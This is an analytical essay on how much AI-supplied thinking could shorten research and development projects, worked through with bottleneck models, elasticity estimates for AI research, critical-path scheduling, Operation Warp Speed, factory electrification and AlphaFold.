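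This supports the claim that stage lengths depend on conditions elsewhere in a project, but it fits the scarcity argument imperfectly. The scientist in the model is human and short of time, and AI makes that time more valuable. The shorter projects also produce less thorough work, so they don't count as speed-ups here, because a speed-up must produce the same result.

### How readily thought replaces experiments

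Economists describe such choices with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another while output stays the same. If the price of experiments rises by 1 per cent relative to that of thought, and a cost-conscious developer responds by using 2 per cent more thought per experiment, the elasticity is 2. If the developer hardly changes the mixture, the elasticity is close to zero.

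A standard formula assumes that the elasticity, written σ, is the same whatever the mixture. Let T be the amount of thought applied per month and E the amount of experiments, building and other physical work, both set at 1 for the original project. With the weights of the example project,

output = (0.4 × T^ρ + 0.6 × E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Output here means progress per month, so doubling it halves the duration. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the formula becomes 1/(0.4/T + 0.6/E). With E left at 1, this is Amdahl's formula for a project in which 40 per cent of the work runs T times faster. Amdahl's law is therefore one case among many, and the others give quite different answers. (At an elasticity of exactly 1, where the formula would divide by zero, it turns into T^0.4 × E^0.6.)

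| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the thought | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.8 | 99 |
| 1 | 6.3 | none |
| 2 | 21 | none |

For any elasticity below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with T approaches zero as thought grows, and output approaches a ceiling of (1/0.6)^(σ/(1 − σ)). If the elasticity is 1 or above, output can grow without limit even if the physical work never increases.

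A ceiling can be lower than Amdahl's. His formula describes stages that take turns, so every month saved on one comes off the total. If thinking and experiments must go on side by side in fixed proportions, the slower one sets the pace, and speeding up thought alone saves no time. The elasticity is then zero, and a value of 0.25 lies between this case and Amdahl's.

Hidden thinking time makes the elasticity look higher. In the version of the example with 12 rounds of experiments, the true ceiling was 2.5. Someone who trusted the recorded shares of 0.4 and 0.6 would need an elasticity of about 0.64 to explain that ceiling, although the apparatus was no more replaceable than before. The table's last column is also easy to misread. A developer with a hundred times the thought gets 4.8 times the output at an elasticity of 0.9 and 6.3 times at 1, so whether there is a ceiling makes little difference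 at that point.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply the same kind of formula to the whole economy. They divide production into a physical part, the work of changing things in the world, and an intelligence part, the work of deciding how to change them well. Better teaching materials, for instance, improve a school only to a limited extent if the number of teachers and classrooms stays the same. When the elasticity of substitution between the two parts is below 1 and the physical part is fixed, the returns to extra intelligence shrink towards zero, which they call saturation.

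They reason that intelligence reduces waste in how tools are used, so it can't help once a tool is working at its physical and institutional limits. How much AI could gain therefore depends on how far today's tools are from those limits. The apparatus in the example ran for 12 months out of 36, so with perfect planning the same experiments could be done up to three times as fast, at which point the apparatus would be running constantly. Laboratories that already keep their equipment busy around the clock have much less to gain.

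Kording and Marinescu also point out that research productivity has fallen as the number of researchers rose, and that computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual economic growth. Both findings are consistent with saturation, but they could have other causes. Research may have become less productive because the easier discoveries came first, which would happen even if thought could freely replace experiments.

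### Moving the money as well

When thought becomes cheap, a developer can spend the savings on the steps that are still slow. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models this with a research organisation that divides a fixed budget among many tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, so as to make progress as fast as possible. A parameter θ expresses the strength of bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ), so θ = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5, which is Amdahl's case.

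Statistics for the United States and other rich countries suggest that about two thirds of research spending goes on labour and the other third on machines, materials and buildings. Jones supposes that machines become infinitely productive at everything in that third. With θ = −1, progress becomes 2.25 times as fast, whereas Amdahl's formula gives only 1.5. The difference arises because the machine tasks no longer cost anything, so the organisation can spend 1.5 times as much on the human tasks. Those tasks then go 1.5 times as fast, which raises the total speedup to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25.

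If 40 per cent of the example project's budget went on thinking, matching its share of the time, free thought would release enough money to increase the budget for the other stages by two thirds. Under Jones's assumptions, those stages would then take 43.2 months instead of 72, and the project's speed-up would be 2.78. This requires every remaining stage to go faster in proportion to spending. A second test rig may well shorten the experiments, but a regulator will not usually decide sooner because the applicant has more to spend.

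In Jones's model, the gains are smaller when AI improves only some of the tasks that machines do. If it improves half of them, progress is 1.44 times as fast. The gains are much larger when AI takes over tasks from people. With infinitely productive AI and θ = −1, taking over a quarter of the human tasks makes progress up to 4 times as fast, and taking over 90 per cent makes it up to 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires taking over about half. Jones concludes that the number of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He expects very large effects in pure mathematics and software design, and perhaps modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

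*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) draws on Jones to argue that each extra unit of computing power is worth less if a company adds computing power for its AI agents much faster than it adds people, and the agents can do only some of the AI research.

Jones uses arithmetic to argue that bottlenecks are strong. A computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This is a fair warning against expecting progress to follow the speed of one task. The same history also supports the scarcity argument. Economists without computers can't have spent much time inverting large matrices, because it was so slow. A record of their working hours would have shown almost nothing to gain from faster arithmetic, because it would have left out the methods that faster arithmetic later made practical.

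### Measuring the elasticity

The arguments for a ceiling depend on an elasticity of substitution below 1, but few of the available estimates concern thought and experiments. Jones relies on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a θ of about −1 for the median field. That study used differences in the people who contributed to each piece of research, so its estimate reflects how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one rather than how well planning makes up for a missing experiment. Kording and Marinescu take their figure from research on labour and capital in manufacturing.

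Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly for AI research. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. They examined how each company's computing power per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If computing per employee rises by 2 per cent when its relative price falls by 1 per cent, the elasticity is 2. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which implies that researchers and computing power replace each other easily.

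Whitfill and Wu's second calculation gave almost the opposite answer. Frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, need more computing every year, and researchers may learn little from experiments on much smaller models. If so, research depends on how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford. The price of each has risen faster than wages. When Whitfill and Wu adjusted for the size of frontier models, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, where extra thought is useless without extra experiments.

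The second, lower estimate deserves less weight than the contrast suggests. Companies do not publish how much computing they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of what they used for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. They acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also makes research computing per employee a third of training computing divided by staff, so after adjusting for training computing, only the number of staff varies. The second estimate therefore reflects how hiring moved with wages and computing prices, and provides little evidence about how companies substitute between thought and experiments.

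The higher figure is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating computing prices. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1, the dividing line in their argument. It is within about one standard error of 1, so the true value could be on either side. The staff numbers also include people who do no research, and the wages for many years come from job advertisements and salary websites.

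Whitfill and Wu's second model includes a term for how well researchers can predict a method's performance at the frontier from smaller tests. If tests a thousand times smaller are enough, the same computing power allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. The model treats this predictive ability as fixed. This matters for the scarcity argument because AI systems that got better at such predictions would turn extra thought into extra experiments, and an elasticity estimated while people made the predictions would understate what thought could do. This has limits, because some methods work only on large models. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that training with human feedback, which worked on GPT-3, might not have improved the much smaller GPT-2.

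Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed. They cite Whitfill and Wu for the claim that software improvements could not set off explosive progress if the computing needed for experiments grew in proportion to frontier training runs. They say it is unclear whether computing needs do grow this way, because researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models. They found no direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would delay progress.

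### Imagining a faster company

Asking experienced researchers to plan for abundant thought gives an estimate that does not depend on the elasticity. Forethought's interviewers asked five researchers to recall a large project that had taken at least a month, and to estimate how long it would have taken in the imagined company. One said it would have gone 50 per cent faster, another 2 to 10 times faster, a third 8 to 11 times faster and a fourth 10 times faster. The fifth gave no figure. The third researcher's project had taken eight months, and they estimated that it would have taken three or four weeks, with some chance of less than one week.

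Counting only the thirtyfold speed, and not the extra copies, gives a serial fraction of 0.66 for a project that goes 1.5 times as fast and 0.07 for one that goes 10 times as fast. Both figures could be right, because the projects were different. But the interviewees also disagreed about AI progress as a whole, with answers ranging from about 2 to 20 times the usual pace. They differed on whether the speed-up would grow over longer periods. The most cautious researcher expected 3 years of progress to take 2 years and 30 years of progress to take 10, so the speed-up rises from 1.5 to 3. Another expected 3 years of progress in less than 4 months, but 10 years of progress only in 3 or 4 years, so the speed-up falls from 10 to about 3.

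Forethought found the interviewees through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect rapid progress. Their answers are still useful here because the interviewees re-planned real projects instead of removing one recorded stage. Most thought the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run, though some still expected large gains from using the available computing better.

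Greenblatt and Lifland address the same question by using what the slow company in the first section would lose as a guide to what faster researchers would gain. The full comparison has three companies with the same total amount of computing, measured in years of use of the H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | Slow | Normal | Automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
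| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Chips available throughout | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

The automated company fits 50 years of work into one calendar year because its AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Because large staffs are hard to coordinate, Greenblatt and Lifland make the slow company's staff only 5 times smaller than a normal company's, while the automated company's is 50 times larger. Chan and colleagues make a shorter version of this argument from symmetry, observing that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they were ten times slower.

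The formula with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 shows what this symmetry assumes. In the next table, the amount of thought is multiplied or divided by 50, while the physical work stays the same.

| Elasticity | Slowdown with a fiftieth of the thought | Speed-up with 50 times the thought |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.6 | 1.64 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 11.8 |

Gains and losses match only if the elasticity is exactly 1. In Amdahl's case, losing thought is disastrous but adding more does little, so someone can consistently believe that the slow company would fail and that the automated one would be barely faster than the normal one. Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this possibility using the example of a wheat farm, where a hundredth of the usual water would ruin the harvest but a hundred times the usual amount would not improve it much.

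They doubt that AI research is like the farm, because the computing used in it has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012. They argue that if labour and computing had to stay in a narrow balance, the extra computing would have stopped helping long ago. A reader objected that the relevant input is the number of experiments near the frontier, which did not grow in the same way. Greenblatt tentatively answered that an automated company could aim for a smaller frontier model and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that using a model about a thousand times smaller would mean losing the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which seemed acceptable to him.

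A separate objection is that AI companies developed their current methods for today's ratio of labour to computing. The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher and no established way to use them. It couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, because that takes longer than a week. Past growth in computing was enormous, but it took many years, and researchers changed their methods along the way. An industry that had always had few researchers and vast computing power would probably have learned to finish training runs in a day and to automate the choice of settings. It would still be slower than the real industry, but not by as much as a company put in that position overnight.

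The imagined slowdown therefore has two causes, lost labour and unsuitable methods, and only the first reverses when labour becomes abundant. If a tenfold slowdown consisted of a factor of 4 from lost labour and 2.5 from poor methods, the symmetry argument would support a fourfold gain for the automated company, not a tenfold one. That company would also start with unsuitable methods, since it has one chip per researcher instead of 2,500. But with 200,000 researchers and 50 years of working time, it would be in a far better position to replace those methods than the slow company, which has a week.

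## Changing the order of the work

The last section's version of the example project, with 12 months of apparatus time, would last 48 months even if thinking took no time. That total applies when each stage ends before the next begins. A developer who lets stages overlap can finish sooner without shortening any of them.

### The critical path

To find the critical path, a planner lists the steps that each step has to wait for. A step can start once the last of these has ended. The planner then traces back from the end of the project, going from each step to the one that held it up. The steps on this route make up the critical path. Every other step has some slack, which means it can run late by a certain amount without delaying the project.

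The answer depends on which waits the planner writes down. Some are necessary, since a laboratory cannot test a sample that does not exist yet, while others are only prudent. A company usually waits for proof that a design works before it builds the factory, because it does not want to pay for a factory it cannot use, but it could physically build earlier. A historian who knows only when each stage began and ended cannot tell which kind of wait separated the stages.

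Suppose the developer in the example starts building on the first day, alongside the experiments.

| Stage | Length in months | One after another | Factory started early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 12 | months 0 to 12 | months 0 to 12 |
| Factory | 24 | months 12 to 36 | months 0 to 24 |
| Approval | 12 | months 36 to 48 | months 24 to 36 |

The project now takes 36 months, a speed-up of 3.3. The factory is on the critical path and the experiments have 12 months of slack.

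If the experiments show at month 12 that the design is wrong, the developer has to scrap a half-built factory and start again with a corrected design. The project then takes 48 months, the same as under the cautious plan. If the design is equally likely to be right or wrong, the project takes 42 months on average, a speed-up of 2.9. Starting early never delays the project in this example, provided the corrected design works, but it can waste money. If the factory costs $240 million, scrapping it half-built wastes $120 million. The developer therefore loses an average of $60 million to save an average of 6 months, or $10 million per month saved.

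Better thinking lowers the cost of each month saved. If simulation and criticism raised the chance of a sound design from 50 to 90 per cent, the average waste would fall to $12 million and the average saving would rise to 10.8 months, or about $1.1 million per month saved. Shorter experiments also help, even though they have slack in the schedule. If the developer could learn the same things in 6 months of apparatus time, it would discover a bad design at month 6, and a project that started with one would take 42 months instead of 48.

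Careful planning may remove the gamble. Suppose the first 12 months of building are spent on the site, the foundations and the power supply, which any version of the design would need. The developer can do this work during the experiments and install the equipment afterwards, so the project takes 36 months whether or not the first design was right. Identifying work that doesn't depend on the experiments is a planning task, so AI could plausibly help.

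Even without AI, the original team could have built the factory during its 36 months of experiments, which would have cut the project from 120 months to 96. Its reasons for not doing so might still apply when thought is abundant.

### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme that aimed to produce 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first ready by January 2021. It also tried several routes at once, backing six companies that used three technologies. Two of the six vaccines had emergency authorisation by December 2020, less than a year after scientists sequenced the virus and faster than any earlier vaccine in the United States. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compares the companies' approach with normal practice.

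Companies normally develop a vaccine in sequence, and two of them told GAO that they do so partly to limit financial risk. Each stage is expensive, especially the late ones, and its results help a company judge whether the next will succeed. Much of the usual order is therefore prudent but not necessary. However, even a cautious company has to make some vaccine during development, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the manufacturing process before it licenses a vaccine.

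In 2020 the companies started large-scale manufacturing while their trials were still collecting data. By January 2021 five of the six had begun phase 3, the large trials that test whether a vaccine works, before completing phase 1, the small trials that check its safety. At least three began testing on people before finishing certain animal studies.

Some steps also became shorter. One company said it might normally spend 6 months reviewing its phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but this time it took 3 weeks. Another chose a dose that people tolerated and that had the best chance of working, instead of looking for the smallest effective dose. The companies also followed trial participants for less time before their vaccines' first public use. An application for a full licence typically includes at least 6 months of safety data, whereas the December authorisations relied on a median of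 about 2 months. The trials continued afterwards, so the companies postponed the rest of the follow-up rather than dropping it.

All six companies still gathered safety and antibody data from a small number of people before they began large trials. Participants still waited 3 weeks between doses of the Pfizer vaccine and 4 weeks between doses of Moderna's. Most side effects appear within six weeks of vaccination, and faster analysis would not have made them appear sooner. The companies generally gave up waits that limited financial risk and kept the one that most directly protected volunteers, although starting human trials before the animal studies were complete is a partial exception.

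They could make that exception because they had done part of the work before 2020. One company had more than ten earlier animal toxicity studies of vaccines made with the same technology. None had raised a safety concern, and the company saw no need for new ones. Janssen had already used its method for an Ebola vaccine. In 2013, a military research agency had awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million to develop its technology, according to a later GAO report on the vaccine contracts. Measuring development time from January 2020 leaves out this earlier work, and a project without it would probably gain less from overlapping its stages.

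### Who paid for the risk

Between March and November 2020, the government made awards worth $12.8 billion for vaccine development and an initial 600 million doses. That total overstates the cost of the risk, because much of the money paid for vaccine that people later received. A better measure is the $4.6 billion in initial production awards to AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, whose vaccines still had no US authorisation at the end of March 2021. The government would not necessarily lose all of that, because the vaccines could still succeed and, according to GAO, the government could terminate the agreements and pay only for work done.

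Public money mattered more to some companies than to others. Moderna received $430 million for trials and other development work, then milestone payments that helped its cash flow and did not depend on FDA authorisation. Pfizer took no development money. The government promised it $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable on delivery and only after authorisation, and Pfizer won authorisation a week before Moderna. So a large company could bear the risk of overlapping stages by itself, at least when it had a guaranteed buyer. Money did not guarantee speed, however, since Sanofi had not begun phase 3 by the end of March 2021 despite a production award of $1.8 billion, almost as large as Pfizer's.

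Urgency is harder to separate from money because all six companies worked in the same emergency. The emergency gave them a buyer, access to emergency authorisation and a fast-spreading disease. The rapid spread made it quicker to see whether vaccinated people fell ill less often. But the emergency also slowed some steps. One manufacturing site waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week, because manufacturers worldwide needed the same items. By the end of January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, far fewer than the programme's target of 300 million. If AI led many developers to build early at the same time, they might face similar queues for equipment.

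Abundant thought might have shortened the review between trial phases, although people cut that to 3 weeks without it. It would not have provided a government willing to buy vaccines that might fail. But a developer that spends less on thinking has money left over, like the research organisation in Jones's model, and could use it to cover some of the risk. In the example, if the factory cost as much as the original 48 months of thinking, the savings would cover the loss of a half-built factory twice over.

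### Dividing work among more minds

When stages overlap or many copies of an AI system run at once, someone has to divide the work, keep the parts consistent and combine the results. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, argued in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. Experienced members have to stop and train the newcomers, and the number of pairs who may need to talk grows roughly with the square of the team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs and twenty form 190. Liang extends this quadratic growth to teams of people and AI agents.

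Suppose each member of a team spends 1 per cent of the working day keeping up with each other member. A team of 50 then does the work of about 25 people who never have to talk, and enlarging it further soon reduces the total. If keeping up took a tenth as long, output would still peak, but at about 500 members doing the work of 250. Real organisations avoid some of this communication by splitting into groups, so that most members need to talk to only a few others, but somebody then has to decide where to split the work.

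*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) treats the ability to do this as a separate technology. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch AI, points out that standard models of economic growth assume each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion. In his model, useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools for dividing, coordinating and recombining their work. His example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let one project productively use more computing power at once.

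He illustrates the limit with a factory that makes robots and wants to make them faster or more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at the same time, but somebody has to build the simulator first. Better robots might later make it possible to rebuild the whole factory quickly, so the limit depends on the tools available and could change considerably.

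The first section's figure of 84 months for the example project with unlimited minds does not account for this. If the available tools let the developer use only six times as many minds as the original team, the 36 months of divisible thinking shrink to 6 and the project takes 90 months. Even a thousand times as many minds would not shorten the project further until the tools improved.

Trammell mainly asks whether automated AI research would set off an explosion, in which better AI systems speed up the research that produces the next ones and progress keeps accelerating. He distinguishes three cases.

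1. Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort. The limit then has no effect, and the standard models' forecast stands.
2. It improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
3. It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

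If the supply of AI researchers grew tenfold each year while the number that could usefully work together only tripled, a company would have 100 times as many researchers after two years but could use only 9 times as many. Past growth rates cannot show which of these limits applies. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, records of human projects contain little evidence about how many researchers can usefully work together, and a forecast based on them could be too optimistic about the effect of adding millions of AI researchers.

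He also gives reasons why AI teams may coordinate better than human ones. New copies can start with the same training and information, so they don't need years of education or an introduction to the project, which removes one cause of Brooks's law. They can share code and experiment logs directly, and unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Designers may eventually be able to make AI researchers think more differently from one another than people do, although Trammell says they are currently much more alike and calls this a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

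These advantages could produce a large jump when AI systems replace human researchers, but Trammell expects a growing population of AI systems to reach a new limit eventually. Coordination also doesn't shorten experiments made up of many sequential computations. More chips let a company run more of these experiments at once, but only advances such as faster chips shorten each one.

Trammell concedes that hardly anyone has measured any of this. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and a fixed time to work on it. This would show the point at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that point moves. Without these tests, we can't say which of the three cases is most likely.

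### Electric motors in factories

A better way of organising work can take decades to spread. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses the history of the electric motor to examine why computers and other innovations had brought such disappointing gains in measured productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes that history in detail.

In a nineteenth-century factory, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts connected the machines to the shafts. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever the sequence of the work. When manufacturers first bought large electric motors in the 1880s and 1890s, they used them to turn the same shafts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, many factories used a separate motor and short shaft for each group of machines, which typically cut coal use by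 20 to 25 per cent. The saving hardly affected total costs, because fuel for electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of them.

The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A manufacturer could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use cranes where the shafts and belts had been in the way, and extend the building without stopping production. An engineering professor who collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that output often rose by 20 or 30 per cent, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. These were the manufacturers' own estimates, and satisfied customers may have been more likely to report.

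Factories adopted electric motors slowly. Motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, but they supplied less than 5 per cent of the power for driving machines in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Giving each machine its own motor became the usual method only in the 1920s. Manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919 and by 3.1 per cent afterwards. David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* attributes this acceleration to a new way of running factories based on electric power, but not to technology alone.

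Devine reports that by 1895 some engineers already thought every tool should have its own motor, and a few manufacturers were doing this before 1900, so the delay was not due to a lack of the idea. Most engineers advised against it for all but the largest machines. They had some reason to, because separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one shared motor.

### Which delays would apply to AI

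Few manufacturers wanted to write off equipment that still worked, so the new arrangement spread more easily in new factories. A developer with an expensive laboratory built around human researchers may hesitate in the same way. A developer that starts a project with new facilities, or whose project is mainly software, has less reason to hesitate.

Machine tools also had to change. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their models for individual motors, and in 1928 a textbook still described motors built into machine tools as a trend. Laboratory instruments and test rigs made for human operators could slow AI-led development in a similar way. AI systems might design replacements quickly, but somebody would still have to manufacture and install them.

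Electricity supply was another obstacle. In 1909 manufacturers generated 64 per cent of their motors' power themselves, and many small firms could not afford a power plant. By 1919 manufacturers bought 57 per cent of this power from utilities. This obstacle seems weaker for AI in one respect, because companies already sell access to AI systems over the internet and a small developer does not need its own data centre. It would return if demand for computing power exceeded supply.

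Habits of thought mattered too. Until the 1890s most manufacturers saw electricity as a way to bring power to the factory and did not think of reorganising the work inside it. A developer who uses AI to finish the original 48 months of thinking sooner, but leaves the rest of the schedule alone, makes a similar choice. An AI system could propose a better schedule on the first day, but the people who control the budget would have to accept it. Reorganisation also affected employment. According to the History News Network, workers who could start and stop their own machines made more decisions, so they needed more training and different contracts. Such needs would persist wherever people continue to work alongside AI.

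The industry as a whole took decades to change, but individual firms moved much faster. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a new factory with workshops in six wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to drive from a central shaft. A well-funded AI-led project could reorganise its own work just as early. So the slow spread of electric motors is better evidence about how soon AI will speed up technology projects in general than about how fast the first reorganised projects can go.

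## Choosing a different technical route

With thinking time cut to zero and the factory started on the first day, the example project takes 36 months, 24 for the factory and 12 for approval. The developer needs that factory only because of how it has chosen to make the product. If an existing plant could make a slightly different design, the recorded 24 months would no longer apply. A serial fraction is therefore specific to a route, the technical method a project uses to reach its goal, and a developer who finds another route faces that route's stages instead.

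Some routes are shorter because they need fewer trials. A chemist who can measure why a sample failed learns more from each attempt than one who sees only that it failed, and may need four attempts instead of twelve. On other routes, a calculation replaces a trial. This can save more time, but the developer has to trust the calculation. A developer can also choose a design that existing factories can make, which avoids building a new factory but rules out designs that might have worked better. If the product is worse, the time saved doesn't count as a speed-up.

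### The example project on a new route

Suppose the new route needs 4 rounds of experiments instead of 12, each using one month of apparatus time, and a 6-month refit of an existing plant instead of a new factory that takes 24 months to build. The refit runs alongside the experiments, approval still takes 12 months, and thinking takes no time.

| Plan | Experiments | Factory or refit | Approval | Months in all | Speed-up |
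|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old route | 12 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 3.3 |
| Fewer rounds only | 4 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 3.3 |
| Refit only | 12 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 5.0 |
| Both | 4 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 6.7 |

Cutting the experiments saves six months only if the refit replaces the factory, because the factory is otherwise on the critical path. After both changes, approval takes up two thirds of the project's duration, so even a perfect route could save only another six months.

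People could have had part of this gain without AI. A human team that knew the new route would have needed 72 months, with 48 for thinking, 12 for four rounds of running the apparatus and analysing the results, and 12 for approval. The serial fraction of the new route is 18/72, or 0.25. On the old route it is 48/120, or 0.4, because only 12 of the 36 months recorded as experiments were apparatus time. The route and the overlap together account for a factor of 1.67, and faster thinking for a factor of 4. The route counts as a gain from AI only if people would not have found it themselves.

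### Amodei's argument

Dario Amodei's forecast of a great acceleration in biology depends on finding new routes. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), lists five factors that limit what intelligence can achieve:

- The outside world moves at its own speed, so cells grow no faster for a cleverer experimenter.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
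- Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict.
- Laws, habits and the duty not to harm people rule out some shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

He accepts that these factors will hold AI back at first, but he expects many of them to limit it less in the long run. AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what once required live animals, or build an instrument that collects the missing data. In his words, intelligence "increasingly routes around the other factors", though they never disappear completely.

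How much this helps depends on how long the new method takes to invent. Suppose the developer in the example already has the refit but needs 18 months to invent the method that cuts the experiments from 12 rounds to 4. The first project then takes 36 months, compared with 24 using the old method. Each later project takes 18 months, so a developer doing projects one after another breaks even by the end of the third. A ceiling computed from the old method could therefore hold for the first project but not over a long series.

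Amodei estimates that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a technique for measuring or altering living things. He is optimistic about the field because he thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He argues that a tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, and that people could often have made them years earlier.

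His main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. He writes that biologists had known of the system since the 1980s and took another 25 years to realise they could use it this way. However, in the 1980s they had found only a puzzling pattern of repeated DNA. Experiments in the 2000s showed that the pattern belonged to an immune system, which biologists had to know before they could repurpose it. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) also notes that knowing the structure of CRISPR's cutting protein was critical to developing and refining the tool. The 25 years therefore included necessary experiments as well as missed insights. Better researchers might have run those experiments much sooner, but better thinking could have saved at most 25 years.

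The rest of Amodei's evidence has similar weaknesses. People who make several discoveries may be more skilled, but the first success also brings them money and a better laboratory. Amodei says that some discoveries, such as mRNA vaccines, were late because the scientific community did not support them. More thought would not have removed that delay unless it had persuaded funders. His examples are also all successes, and many small, unpromising projects presumably led nowhere.

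Amodei does not expect AI to remove every delay, because he thinks experiments and hardware need some minimum number of repetitions, each of which takes time. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. His forecast therefore relies heavily on many discoveries proceeding in parallel, each of which could still take a year or more.

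### AlphaFold and the length of drug projects

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. Determining one structure by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Assessors in a regular blind contest for such predictions treat a score of 90 as equal to experimental accuracy. Up to 2016, winning teams rarely averaged more than 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and the second scored nearly 90 in 2020. Experimenters had solved about 130,000 structures in five decades. DeepMind published 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later.

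Experimenters have nevertheless kept working at the same rate. Hill and Stein counted the protein structures deposited in a public archive between 2017 and early 2024, about 61,600 after removing near-duplicates and coronavirus proteins, and found no decline after AlphaFold's release in July 2021. More than 60 per cent of the structures deposited near the end of that period came from data collected after the release, so researchers were not just finishing old projects.

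Structural biologists may prefer to go on doing what they trained for, but AlphaFold's predictions also leave out things that researchers need to know. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predicted and experimental structures, in which about 10 per cent of the components that AlphaFold had placed with very high confidence had meaningful errors in position. AlphaFold also typically predicts a protein's default shape, whereas a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a particular molecule binds to it. Henderson, in *AlphaFold in drug discovery*, warns that whether a prediction is reliable enough for a decision about chemistry depends on the protein and the question.

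AlphaFold did make one step of the experiment easier. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the structure. This is easier and faster if they can start from the structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, they used this shortcut for just under half of the proteins that didn't resemble any with a known structure. Afterwards, the share rose by 21 percentage points. They still had to grow the crystals and take them to an X-ray facility.

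A prediction can also help researchers choose which experiment to run. The biochemist Andrea Pauli had spent years studying how sperm and egg cells fuse. AlphaFold predicted the structure of a protein with no known role in reproduction, which led her team to suspect that it worked with two other sperm proteins to recognise the egg. The team confirmed this with further experiments. AlphaFold probably reduced the number of trials, but the team still needed those experiments to confirm the protein's role.

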